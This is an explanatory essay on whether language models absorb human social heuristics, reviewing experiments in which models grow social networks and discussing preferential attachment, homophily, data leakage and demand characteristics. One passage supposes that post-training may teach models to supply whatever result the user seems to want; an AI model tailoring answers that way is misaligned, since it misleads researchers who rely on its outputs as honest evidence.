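# Do large language models absorb human social heuristics in pretraining and reuse them in new social tasks?

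## What a social heuristic is and what is claimed about language models

Large language models are programs trained to continue text, using a very large body of mostly human writing. Companies train them further into assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Social scientists have begun to use these models as stand-ins for people. A researcher describes a social situation, the model answers as one of the people in it, and many such answers make up a simulated group. These groups often resemble human ones. There are several explanations for the resemblance, and they lead to different predictions about what a model will do in a situation unlike any in its training text.

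Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which models decide whom to connect with. *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) reports one such experiment with four models, from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The researchers told the model that it was a new member of a growing social network and had a certain attribute, such as being male. They then gave it a random selection of existing members, each with a meaningless four-letter name, a number of connections and an attribute of the same kind. Each attribute had two possible values (male or female, liberal or conservative, under thirty or not, and so on), and in one version the list gave only the number of connections. The model had to pick a fixed number of members and answer with only their names. A program then added the links and updated the connection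 counts for the next newcomer. Every decision was a fresh query, so a model had no memory of its earlier picks. Each network started with four members, all linked to one another, and grew to a fixed size (1,500 members in the basic experiment). Mehdizadeh and Hilbert collected more than a million decisions in all.

The models tended to pick popular members and members like themselves, as people often do. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had expected something like this. They say they used familiar social terms in the prompt to align the task with the model's "pretrained knowledge of human behavior", which makes it possible to study how models "internalize and reproduce social biases and heuristics".

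This combines three claims. The first is that words like "member" and "connections" activate knowledge that neutral wording would not. The second is that the model acquired this knowledge in pretraining, when it learned from human text. The third is that the model uses the knowledge to guide its own choices in a task that is new to it, not only to describe how people behave.

Each of these could be false while the others are true. A model might pick popular members under any wording, in which case the social terms make no difference. It might have acquired the habit after pretraining, when a company trained it to be a helpful assistant. Or it might show the habit only in tasks that closely resemble something in its training text. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert offer the claim as their reason for writing the prompt as they did, but do not test it. They describe no condition without the social wording,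 and they leave other ways of prompting to future work. They attribute the models' choices to "training data and fine-tuning" in their conclusion, without specifying which stage of training was responsible.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. That text contains traces of social behaviour, such as who answers whom in a forum thread or who befriends whom in a novel. It also contains descriptions of social behaviour, from proverbs about birds of a feather to sociology textbooks. A model could learn from either, but learning to predict a description of a behaviour is not obviously the same as learning to behave that way.

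A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Given the network prompt, it might well add made-up members to the list.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. "Fine-tuning" is a looser term for such further training. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert queried assistants, so both pretraining and post-training shaped the answers they collected, and one cannot tell from their data alone how much each contributed.

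### Social heuristics in psychology

Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. Hertwig and Herzog (2009), in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, describe how such a process can work through rules for where to look, when to stop looking, and how to decide from what was found. For example, someone using the "social-circle heuristic" to judge whether trains or long-distance buses are more dangerous first counts accidents in their own experience, then among family, friends, and acquaintances in turn. They stop at the first circle with more accidents of one kind than the other and judge that kind of travel riskier.

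A heuristic is social when people use it to deal with others, or when it uses other people as a source of information. Hertwig and Herzog mention sharing resources, choosing allies and mates, and guessing what others intend. They list twelve candidates, including "imitate the majority", "imitate the successful", equal division, and tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. To illustrate imitating the majority, they describe a choice between two similar restaurants, where people tend to join the longer queue. A newcomer to a network who links to the member with the most connections does something very similar, relying on other people's choices to make up for missing information.

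The psychologist David Rand and colleagues proposed the social heuristics hypothesis to explain how people acquire such rules for cooperation. In their account, people meet the same partners repeatedly in daily life, and helping usually benefits them because others help in return. They therefore internalise cooperation as a default and carry it into unfamiliar situations, including ones where it does not benefit them. With time to reflect, they may notice this and act more selfishly. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand's later review of the experiments, gives a more general version, in which intuition favours what typically brings the highest payoff, while deliberation favours what brings the highest payoff in the current situation.

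The usual test is the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players. In a single round, a player earns the most by keeping everything. Rand and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds.

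Horowitz and Michalaki's *Social Heuristics Hypothesis* describes how 21 teams repeated one of these experiments. The original difference in giving between hurried and delayed players was 8.6 percentage points, but the teams found a difference of −0.37 points, which is effectively zero. When they excluded everyone who had missed the time limits, as the original researchers had done, the difference was 10.37 points. But quick deciders tend to give more anyway, so removing slow deciders from the hurried group can produce such a gap even if intuition has no effect. Capraro's *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (2019) analysed a wider range of social decisions and found less flattering defaults: people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially at a risk to themselves), and dislike coming off worse than others.

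The hypothesis is therefore uncertain as an explanation of why people cooperate. Its general idea, that habits formed in familiar situations are reused in unfamiliar ones, carries over to language models, but the analogy is loose. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, not for cooperating or choosing its friends well. Any social habits a model gained from pretraining would be second-hand, learned from the writing of people whose own habits had succeeded or failed.

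### Habits, biases, stereotypes and beliefs

Papers on language models often don't distinguish heuristics from biases. A heuristic is a procedure, while a bias is a systematic deviation of the results from some standard, so a claim of bias has to specify the standard. For example, a newcomer to a network who links to people of the same age is following a heuristic, but whether the resulting network is biased depends on whether we compare it with random mixing, with real networks of that kind, or with some norm of equal treatment. The two words are closely associated because, from the 1970s onwards, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky traced many errors in human judgement to heuristics. Hertwig and Herzog resist this association, arguing that a heuristic is neither rational nor irrational in itself and that its success depends on how well it fits the environment. Choosing the restaurant with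 the longer queue works well if the people in it know the restaurant, but badly if they also chose it for its queue.

A stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are typically like, for instance that conservatives associate mainly with other conservatives. Stereotypes matter here because the network prompt gives the model a profile to role-play. A model playing a conservative could pick other conservatives because it favours similar people whatever the attribute, or because it applies a stereotype about conservatives, and its picks on that one attribute would be the same either way.

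A model's stated belief is what it writes when asked. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert collected some stated beliefs while deciding which attributes to study. They asked ten models which traits people usually consider when looking for similar others, then narrowed down the answers using the research literature. Models can evidently describe the human preference for similar company, but that doesn't mean they will act on it. A model that has internalised a heuristic has acquired a disposition that shapes its own choices, and only those choices can give evidence of the disposition.

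Choices are also imperfect evidence. Hertwig and Herzog want a model of a heuristic to describe the process of deciding as well as its outcome, but a list of picked names shows only the outcome. Several quite different processes inside a language model could produce the same list.

### Three patterns in human networks

Network formation has become the main test case partly because its patterns are easy to count. A network consists of participants and the links between them, and a participant's degree is their number of links. In *Network Formation and Dynamics among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) examined whether models' choices show three tendencies that researchers had already described in people.

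Preferential attachment means linking to others with a probability that rises with the number of links they already have. The human evidence comes largely from online platforms such as Twitter and Instagram, where a few accounts have a huge following and a great many have almost none. Preferential attachment produces this distribution, but the distribution does not by itself show that people look at follower counts, since an account may keep attracting followers for the same reason it attracted the early ones.

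Triadic closure is the tendency to link to a friend of a friend. Papachristou and Yuan take the concept from earlier research on human networks, which connects it with group cohesion. They measure it as three times the number of triangles divided by the number of triads, where a triad is two links that meet in one person. If Ann knows Bob and Bob knows Carla, there is one triad and no triangle, so the measure is 0. If Ann then links to Carla, there is one triangle, which contains three triads, so the measure rises to 1. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's task cannot reveal this tendency, because the newcomer never learns who is linked to whom.

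Homophily is the tendency to link to similar others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert cite a study of Twitter during the 2010 American midterm elections, in which users retweeted overwhelmingly within their own political camp. In people, homophily by gender is weaker than political homophily and varies more with the setting; working together in a mixed-gender group often reduces it. People also show the opposite tendency, heterophily, for instance when those with less power or status seek out those with more.

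People who live, study and work among similar others will have similar friends even if they have no preference for similarity, so human friendship data alone don't show such a preference. The experiments with models avoid this problem. In the network task, the computer draws the list of candidates at random, so a surplus of same-group links has to come from the model's choices.

### The linking rule

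De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, write preferential attachment as a formula. The probability that a newcomer links to a member with k connections is proportional to k raised to a power μ (the Greek letter mu):

π(k) ∝ k^μ

The exponent μ measures how strongly a member's popularity affects its chance of gaining the next link. At μ = 0, every member has the same chance, so the network is random and members with very many links are rare. At μ = 1, the linear rule, a member with twice as many links has twice the chance. This produces a "scale-free" network, in which the share of members with a given number of links falls off as a power of that number, slowly enough that a few members collect enormous numbers of links. Values between 0 and 1 give intermediate results. Above 1, popularity counts more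 than proportionally, and the network approaches a hub with spokes, in which a few early leaders hold nearly all the links. According to De Marzo and colleagues, typical online social networks fit the linear rule, and clear departures from μ = 1 in either direction give a different kind of network.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's sample prompt shows members with 7, 2, 6 and 4 connections. If these four were the whole list and the newcomer had one link to make, its chance of linking to each member under the linear rule would be that member's connections divided by the total, 19. Under highest-degree attachment, which always links to the most connected members shown, the newcomer would link to the member with 7 connections.

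| Connections | μ = 0 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | Highest-degree attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25% | 7/19 (37%) | 47% | always |
| 6 | 25% | 6/19 (32%) | 34% | never |
| 4 | 25% | 4/19 (21%) | 15% | never |
| 2 | 25% | 2/19 (11%) | 4% | never |

A single pick barely distinguishes the rules, because the member with 7 connections is also the most likely choice under the linear rule. Repeated picks distinguish them quickly. A newcomer following the linear rule would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of picking that member ten times out of ten. The shape of the finished network is less direct evidence. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert caution that distinguishing a true power law from other lopsided distributions typically requires far larger networks than theirs, perhaps with millions of members.

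Highest-degree attachment is a heuristic in the full sense of Hertwig and Herzog, because it selects the largest number and ignores the rest. But a simple program for finding the maximum would do the same with no knowledge of social life. Linear preferential attachment is harder to produce by accident, and it is the pattern found on human platforms.

Shared attributes can also influence whom a newcomer links to. In the sample prompt, the members with 7 and 4 connections share the newcomer's attribute, and those with 2 and 6 do not. A newcomer with two links to make will choose the member with 7 connections whether it chooses by popularity or by similarity. Its other link will go to the member with 6 connections if it chooses by popularity, and to the member with 4 if it chooses by similarity.

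### Measuring homophily

Counting same-group links is not enough, because the count depends on the size of the groups. If 90% of the members belong to one group and links ignore the attribute entirely, 82% of the links will still join members of the same group (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The assortativity coefficient corrects for this. Written in words, the version that Papachristou and Yuan use is:

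assortativity = (actual same-group share − expected same-group share) / (1 − expected same-group share)

The expected share is what would result if links formed regardless of the attribute, but each group still made and received its actual shares of all links.

Suppose 45% of links run from group A to group A, 45% from group B to group B, 5% from A to B and 5% from B to A. The actual same-group share is 0.9. Each group makes half of the links and receives half, so the expected share is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The coefficient is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. It would be 0 if each of the four directions had 25% of the links, and −1 if half of the links ran from A to B and half from B to A.

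### Four explanations

A model might produce a coefficient of 0.8, or always link to the most popular member, for any of several reasons. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert hold that models absorbed human social habits from human text and that a prompt in familiar social terms triggers them. Another view is that models recognise the experiment, since network formation is a textbook subject, and reproduce the result expected from textbooks. A third, more deflationary view is that models respond to the numbers, names and layout of the prompt. For instance, they might pick the largest figure or favour certain strings of letters regardless of meaning, a preference that De Marzo and colleagues call a token prior. A fourth view is that models repeat a stereotype of social life in which people associate with people like themselves more strictly than they do in reality.

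## The view that models have absorbed human social habits

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert favour an explanation based on the training text. They argue that preferential attachment and homophily are widespread in human societies, so an AI that learned from human patterns should tend to reproduce both. They compare language models to mirrors that reflect, and sometimes enlarge, the biases of the societies they learned from. Papachristou and Yuan say less about causes, but they regard the resemblance as close enough for models to replace people in some experiments. Papachristou calls language models "the best proxy for human behavior that we have so far" in *Human nature also manifests in AI* (2026), a W. P. Carey School of Business article about the pair's research.

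### The argument in premises

None of these researchers sets the argument out formally, but its strongest version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human text records how people choose their friends, partners and contacts.
2. To predict that text well, a model has to learn the regularities in those choices.
3. When models choose contacts themselves, their choices show the same regularities.
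4. The best explanation is that the models learned the regularities from the text and now apply them.

Few people would dispute the first premise. An example illustrates the second. Suppose a story introduces a new pupil who loves chess, then mentions one child with a chessboard and another with a football. A model that has learned the link between shared interests and friendship will give a higher probability to the new pupil sitting beside the child with the chessboard. Similar scenes occur in many texts with different names and hobbies, so learning the general pattern improves prediction far more than memorising any one scene.

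Predicting other people's choices and making one's own are different abilities in a person, but a language model does both by producing the next piece of text. If a prompt tells the model that it is a new member of a network and asks for names, a good continuation is whatever a new member would plausibly answer, so the model can directly use anything it learned about how people choose. This makes the gap between predicting and choosing smaller than it is in people, but doesn't remove it, because the model might instead continue as a sociologist or a helpful assistant would.

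The last step is an inference to the best explanation, and its strength depends on how closely the models' behaviour matches human behaviour in detail. Many things could make a model pick popular members of a network, but fewer could make it reproduce several human tendencies and vary them with the setting as people do. Defenders of the view can also draw on evidence from outside networks, such as the earlier experiments cited in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily* (2026), in which models imitated human fairness and reciprocity and reproduced well-known biases from behavioural economics. But the argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the most detailed evidence for that premise comes from network formation.

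### Networks grown by language models

Papachristou and Yuan tested four main models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o Mini from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. All are now several generations old. The researchers gave each model a profile of its own and a list of candidate profiles, and asked it to choose people to be friends with. The model had to name each person it chose and then give a reason. The researchers put no sample answers in the prompt, so that they could see the models' own preferences. They also varied the setting (a school, a workplace or a community) and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

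To test for preferential attachment, the researchers grew networks of 200 members from nothing. Each newcomer saw the existing members and the names of their contacts, then chose whom to link to. If newcomers chose at random, the most popular 10% of members would receive 10% of the new links. Every model gave them more than this. GPT-3.5 had the weakest preference for popular members, and it weakened further at higher temperatures.

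The models differed in how closely they matched the human pattern. GPT-3.5 at the highest temperature produced networks statistically indistinguishable from those of linear preferential attachment. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 tended to pick the single most connected member, which produced star-shaped networks. The least capable model, at its most random setting, therefore matched human networks best. One might expect the opposite if models get their linking habits from human text, because more capable models are better models of that text. The prompt also allows a non-social explanation. A popular member has a longer contact list and appears in many other members' lists, so a model could favour names that appear often in the prompt.

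The test for triadic closure started with 50 members in two equal groups. Two members had a 50% chance of being linked if they were in the same group and a 10% chance if they were not. Pairs within a group therefore shared about six contacts on average, and pairs across groups shared two or three. Each member in turn saw which contacts it shared with each member it was not yet linked to, then chose a new link. All the models favoured members with more shared contacts, and more than half of the new links stayed within a group. With random choice, only about 35% would have done so at the start, because most of the available members belonged to the other group. Closure also increased when Papachristou and Yuan started from a random network with no groups. This was the steadiest of the three results, because temperature made little difference.

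To test for homophily, the researchers gave each of 50 members a random hobby, favourite colour and location in the United States, with three possible values for each. Members could form up to five links. The assortativity coefficient was positive for every attribute in every model, so the models linked similar members more often than chance would. The researchers then added a lucky number from 0 to 9, which they expected people to ignore. Members with the same lucky number also linked more often than by chance, but the effect was much smaller than for the other attributes.

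Favourite colour mattered about as much as hobby, which is surprising because a shared hobby gives two people something to do together, while a shared favourite colour gives them almost nothing. Papachristou and Yuan connect this result to the minimal group paradigm, psychological experiments in which people favour members of their own group even when the groups are based on something trivial. On this reading, the models have picked up a subtle human tendency that a person designing a simulation might well have left out.

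A simpler process would give similar results, however. A program could link each member to the five others whose profiles match theirs on the most fields, regardless of what the fields mean. It would treat colour and hobby alike but produce a lower coefficient for lucky number. Two members share a lucky number only one time in ten, but share a hobby one time in three, so the people with the most matches will usually match on the attributes with three values. A rough calculation for this set-up gives coefficients of about 0.6 for hobby and 0.25 for lucky number. To show that the models gave lucky numbers less weight because they are unimportant, an experiment would need to give lucky number as few possible values as the other attributes.

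In a further check, a link could form only if the chosen member agreed. The models agreed every time. People sometimes turn each other down, especially popular people who get many requests, so the models behaved more like obliging assistants here than like members of a real network.

Papachristou and Yuan also looked at the overall shape of the networks. They found tightly knit communities, which homophily and triadic closure would both produce, and the small-world property, in which the typical distance between two members grows only slowly as the network gets larger. The small-world result adds little to the argument, because a model with no social habits would also have produced it. In that test, the members began in a ring, each linked to its nearest neighbours, and the model chose new end points for some of the links. Choosing those end points at random is the classic way to produce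 a small world.

### Weighing three tendencies at once

Someone with many contacts in common with a newcomer often has many contacts altogether, and may resemble the newcomer as well. To separate these influences, Papachristou and Yuan used a discrete choice model, a statistical method that economists developed for decisions such as how to travel to work. It gives each candidate a score that depends on the candidate's features, adds some random variation, and assumes that the chooser takes the candidate with the highest total. In their version, the probability of choosing a candidate is:

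P(candidate) ∝ degree^a × similarity^b × shared contacts^c

Similarity is the number of attributes that the chooser and the candidate share. The exponents a, b and c measure preferential attachment, homophily and triadic closure. Their fitted values are the ones that make the observed choices most probable. If b and c are both 0, the formula reduces to the linking rule for popularity alone, with a in place of μ. A negative exponent means the chooser avoids the feature, so a negative b indicates heterophily.

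They applied this to five real networks. Three were Facebook friendship networks from American colleges (Caltech, Swarthmore and the University of Chicago), one consisted of phone calls in Andorra, and one of calls and texts among a company's employees. For each person, the researchers deleted one contact, then gave the model the person's profile and a list of candidates made up of the deleted contact and people the person was not linked to. The lists had 15 candidates in the college networks and 5 in the other two. The researchers left gender out of the Facebook profiles because earlier work had found gender bias in language models.

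In the Caltech network, GPT-4o Mini had a homophily coefficient of 2.13, which means that raising a candidate's similarity score by one unit multiplies the odds of choosing that candidate over an otherwise identical one by about 8.4 (e^2.13). Papachristou and Yuan describe the scores as standardised, which would make one unit a standard deviation, but their formula uses the logarithm of similarity, which would make one unit a 2.7-fold increase. With the formula as written, a candidate with twice as many attributes in common has about 4.4 times the odds of being chosen. Having twice as many friends raises the odds by only about 27%, since the coefficient for degree is 0.34.

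The coefficients for the Caltech and company networks, with candidates drawn at random, were as follows:

| Network | Model | Degree | Similarity | Shared contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Caltech | GPT-4o Mini | 0.34 | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| Caltech | Claude 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Caltech | Llama 3 | 0.28 | 2.43 | 0.84 |
| Company | GPT-3.5 | 1.06 | −0.94 | −0.02 |
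| Company | GPT-4o Mini | 1.38 | −0.85 | 0.87 |
| Company | Claude 3.5 | 0.71 | −2.44 | 1.13 |
| Company | Llama 3 | 1.04 | −0.36 | 0.71 |

The results for the other two college networks were broadly similar to Caltech's. The figures for GPT-4o Mini at Swarthmore and Chicago are identical to the last decimal place, so one set is probably a copying error. In the phone network, similarity counted even more for most of the models, while shared contacts counted slightly against a candidate.

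Papachristou and Yuan conclude that homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, is the dominant tendency. This is clearly right for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3 in the college networks. But Claude 3.5 gave similarity and shared contacts equal weight at Caltech, and GPT-3.5's homophily almost disappeared when a recommendation program, like those that suggest friends on social media, chose the candidates. In the company network, degree (the number of connections a candidate already has) usually had the largest coefficient.

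The best evidence for the view so far is that the preference for similar people reversed between the two kinds of network. Students linked to similar students, while employees linked across ranks. Papachristou and Yuan explain the second pattern by career advancement, since subordinates gain from knowing managers. The program that counts matching fields could not produce this reversal, because it would favour people of the same rank just as it favours people with the same hobby. Reversing the preference requires some information about what the word "manager" means.

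One of the eight company estimates showed homophily instead, with a similarity coefficient of 1.05 for Llama 3 with recommended candidates. In a later check with a newer model, GPT-4.1 Mini, heterophily was clear with 50 candidates, but with 100 the coefficient shrank to −0.23, too small to distinguish from zero. The company and college networks also differ in their attributes. Company profiles include a rank, and college profiles have nothing quite like it. The word "manager" alone might therefore explain the result, regardless of the wider setting.

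The evidence for career motives is weaker still, because it comes from the reasons the models gave. The standard prompt asked for the name before the reason, so the models wrote the reason too late for it to influence the choice. The reason may accurately describe what led to the choice, or it may just be a plausible story.

Deleting real contacts also allowed the models' picks to be compared with actual human choices. GPT-4 picked the deleted friend between 2.2 and 3.2 times as often as random guessing would, depending on the college. It could therefore predict friendships to some extent, but with 15 candidates it still missed the friend about four times out of five. A simple rule based on either shared attributes or shared contacts would also beat random guessing, because real friends tend to have more of both in common than strangers do.

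### The same questions for people and models

Human networks also reflect who had the chance to meet whom, so it is fairer to compare people and models on the same task. Papachristou and Yuan did this with American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In one version, 100 people imagined being college students looking for friends on a social network. In the other, 103 people imagined being ordinary employees who wanted to connect with colleagues.

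Each participant chose one of three candidates. The profiles listed each candidate's number of friends, number of friends in common, and a measure of similarity, which was the number of shared interests (0 to 10) for students and whether the candidate was a co-worker or a manager for employees. Participants then ranked the three kinds of information by how much each had influenced them. The researchers gave the same sets of candidates to five language models.

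As groups, people and models chose in very similar ways. The discrete choice model put the three tendencies in the same order for people and for every language model, in both versions. The researchers also measured the distance between the probabilities that the fitted models gave to each candidate, where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap. The distance was usually below 0.10, so shifting less than a tenth of the choices would have removed the difference, and it never reached 0.32. The stated rankings also agreed almost perfectly, except for Claude 3.5's.

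As students, both people and models favoured similar candidates. Papachristou and Yuan report that, as employees, both favoured managers. However, the methods section codes a manager as 1 and a co-worker as 0, and the reported coefficient is negative. It indicates a preference for managers only if the analysis reversed those values.

This is the most direct support for the third premise, because people and models received the same information. The agreement in order adds only limited support, since three tendencies have only six possible orders and the five language models learned from much the same text. The small distances are less likely to be due to chance. But the task was unusually simple. A student looking for friends hardly needs a social heuristic to choose between a candidate who shares nine interests and one who shares one. People and models may have agreed because both gave the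 sensible answer.

Individual answers matched less well. Rankings from repeated runs of one model resembled each other much more than rankings from different people did. Papachristou told the W. P. Carey School of Business that this could be a concern because human preferences are more diverse, and suggested that models might need more personal profiles for uses such as market research. Part of the difference may come from the survey's design. Running the model a hundred times was closer to asking one person repeatedly than to asking a hundred people, because the model received the same one-line description each time, while the human respondents had different backgrounds.

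The uniformity doesn't refute the view, but it affects what the models could have absorbed. People choose friends by different rules, and the average of their choices may not match any one person's rule. A model that always follows the average has learned something about human social life, but it hasn't acquired any particular person's habits.

### Which attributes divide a network

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied homophily one attribute at a time, using the newcomer task with its four-letter names. They grew networks of 350 members, in which each newcomer saw 50 existing members and linked to three. They chose four fairly simple models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout) to keep down the cost of more than a million decisions.

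Supporters of this view regard the smaller networks as a demanding test of homophily. A newcomer who sees 50 out of 350 members can get a good idea of who is popular, and when the prompt gave only each member's number of connections, the models chose the most connected members. To favour similar members, a model had to pass over some very popular ones.

All four models did so, though to very different degrees. These are the assortativity coefficients, with the average for each attribute in the last column:

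| Attribute | Gemini | GPT-4o Mini | Claude | Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political orientation | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Age | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Religious practice | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Ethnicity | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Social class | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Education | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
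| Gender | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Active or passive interests | 0.28 | −0.22 | −0.32 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

Political orientation divided the networks most sharply, and it is the only attribute for which the four models gave nearly the same result. If liberals and conservatives each make and receive half of the links, a coefficient of 0.96 means that 98% of links stay within one camp. In *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks*, Hilbert calls the resulting picture "eerily similar" to a well-known 2009 graph of political polarisation among people. However, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues report in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks but Overestimate Political Homophily* that models exaggerate the divide.

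In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's results, politics divides the networks most, and the order of the other characteristics varies from model to model. These results don't support their broader conclusion that shared values such as politics and religion divide the networks more than status characteristics such as age and gender. Age had a higher average than religious practice, and they found no statistically significant difference between the two.

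Politics came first in the networks and education was near the bottom, but in the combined ranking from the ten models consulted beforehand, age came second, education third and politics ninth. This suggests that the choices did not come from a general theory of friendship that the models could state. The comparison is loose because most of the ten were different models from the four that made the choices, and their ranking compared many traits with each other, whereas each network involved only one.

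The last row of the table shows an eighth attribute, whether a member had active or passive interests, which Mehdizadeh and Hilbert dropped from the main analysis because the models seemed to interpret it in different ways. GPT-4o Mini and Claude linked active members to passive ones more often than would happen by chance. A model that simply matched labels would have linked "active" to "active" as readily as "liberal" to "liberal". Llama's near-zero coefficient for gender is also evidence against simple label matching. The meaning of a label evidently affects how a model uses it, as one would expect if the models were drawing on knowledge about people.

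Links between groups were also one-sided. In the gender networks, about 45% of links ran from women to women and about 25% from men to men. If men and women each made half of the links, male newcomers chose women about half of the time, while female newcomers chose men about one time in ten. As a result, women averaged 7.4 links and men 4.5. Members without a college degree linked to graduates more than graduates linked to them, and members who did not practise a religion linked to practising members more than the reverse.

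Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that each of these links runs towards the side that society usually considers more attractive. This fits well with the idea of absorbed habits, since a bare preference for similarity would treat both sides alike. But the explanation came after the results, and status or attraction could have explained almost any direction. People without a degree may seek out graduates for their higher status, but the same reasoning would have women seeking out men in many settings, and the models did the opposite. A general preference for profiles marked "female" or "college degree", whoever is choosing, would produce the same asymmetry, and a model could have acquired that preference in post-training.

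### Matching patterns and their causes

The third premise still holds, with qualifications. Language models favour popular people, similar people and friends of friends, and at least some of them adjust to what the attributes mean. Their choices are also more uniform than people's, and sometimes more extreme. The step from this premise to the conclusion is harder to justify, because rival explanations for the match with human behaviour predict many of the same choices. The evidence that meaning matters counts against the crudest version of the idea that models respond only to numbers and matching words, but it is compatible with models recognising the experiment or repeating a stereotype.

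An experiment could keep the numbers and labels in the prompt but remove the social situation. For example, the model could be asked to pick three items, rather than three members, from a list that gives each a value and a category. Neither study had such a condition. Papachristou and Yuan varied the setting between school, work and community, but all three are social, and even the company version of their survey asked the model to choose people to be friends with. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert kept the social wording throughout. Both studies therefore show how models choose when asked to act socially, but not whether they would choose differently when given a plain list.

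## The view that models recognise the experiment and give the expected result

Language models are trained on text that includes research on human behaviour. Textbooks explain why popular people gain more friends, and thousands of articles describe the classic experiments and their results. When a researcher repeats one of these experiments with models as participants, the models' training data may already include the result. On this view, a model matches the prompt to the earlier research and answers in line with the published result. It can do this without any social disposition of its own, just as a student can report the outcome of a famous experiment without sharing the participants' habits.

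Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, describe the problem as data leakage, which means testing a model on material that was in its training text. They consider leakage especially serious for simulated societies, because researchers tend to simulate phenomena that already have a large literature.

On this view, models resemble people because they learned from researchers' descriptions of social life. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also attribute the resemblance to text, but to the traces that social life itself leaves in writing. Unlike their account, this view implies that a model should behave like people in tasks that look like a known study, but stop doing so when the same social situation is presented in an unfamiliar form.

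Some of the network results fit this view poorly. If a model recognised a study of homophily and gave the expected result, it should favour similar members whatever the attribute. But in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks, Llama ignored gender, and GPT-4o Mini and Claude tended to link active members to passive ones. Other results fit the view well. Several models linked to the most connected member every time, as a participant would if they remembered only that newcomers prefer popular people and applied this to each choice separately.

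### Demand characteristics

Psychologists have long had the same worry about human participants. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) uses the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis to a participant. These cues include campus rumours, the laboratory, the instructions and the procedure. For example, students who take the same test before and after a treatment will guess that the experimenter expects a change.

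Orne argued that participants act on such cues because they want the study to succeed. In one informal demonstration, acquaintances were asked to do five push-ups. Those who had agreed to do a favour asked why, while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked where. In another, participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and the experimenter gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. Participants kept going for hours even when a card told them to tear up each finished sheet. Afterwards they interpreted the task as an endurance test or something similar.

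The groups in these demonstrations had only three or four people, but Orne also had evidence from an earlier experiment that guessing the hypothesis can change a result. The predicted effect had appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis. But Orne suspected that very obvious cues can work against the expected result, because participants who realise what the experimenter hopes for may try especially hard to be honest.

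The network prompts contain strong cues about what the experimenter is studying, such as a list that shows only each member's number of connections. A language model has no obvious stake in the success of science, but it could still give the expected result for other reasons. The published result may be the most probable continuation of a prompt that reads like the methods section of a paper. Post-training rewards answers that people approve of, so it might also teach a model to supply what the user seems to want.

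### How often models recognise an experiment

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six criteria. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each one, leaving out those that gave too little information to judge.

| Criterion | Requirement | All studies | Network formation |
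|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% | 81.0% |
| Interaction | Agents affect one another | 92.6% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from round to round | 83.5% | 78.9% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the expected behaviour | 46.7% | 68.4% |
| Unawareness | Most models cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% | 36.8% |
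| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data | 36.1% | 35.0% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six.

To test for unawareness, the auditors gave the original instructions of each study to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They then told each model to forget those instructions, work out what the user intended, and name the social phenomenon under study. Three language models judged whether each answer named the right phenomenon and described how it works. A study failed the test if at least three of the six models identified the phenomenon.

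On average, the models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases, from about 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Games about dividing money were the easiest to identify, and every such study with usable prompts failed. The models identified network formation experiments slightly less often than average, in 60.5% of cases. Going by the percentages, 12 of the 19 network studies with usable prompts failed and 7 passed.

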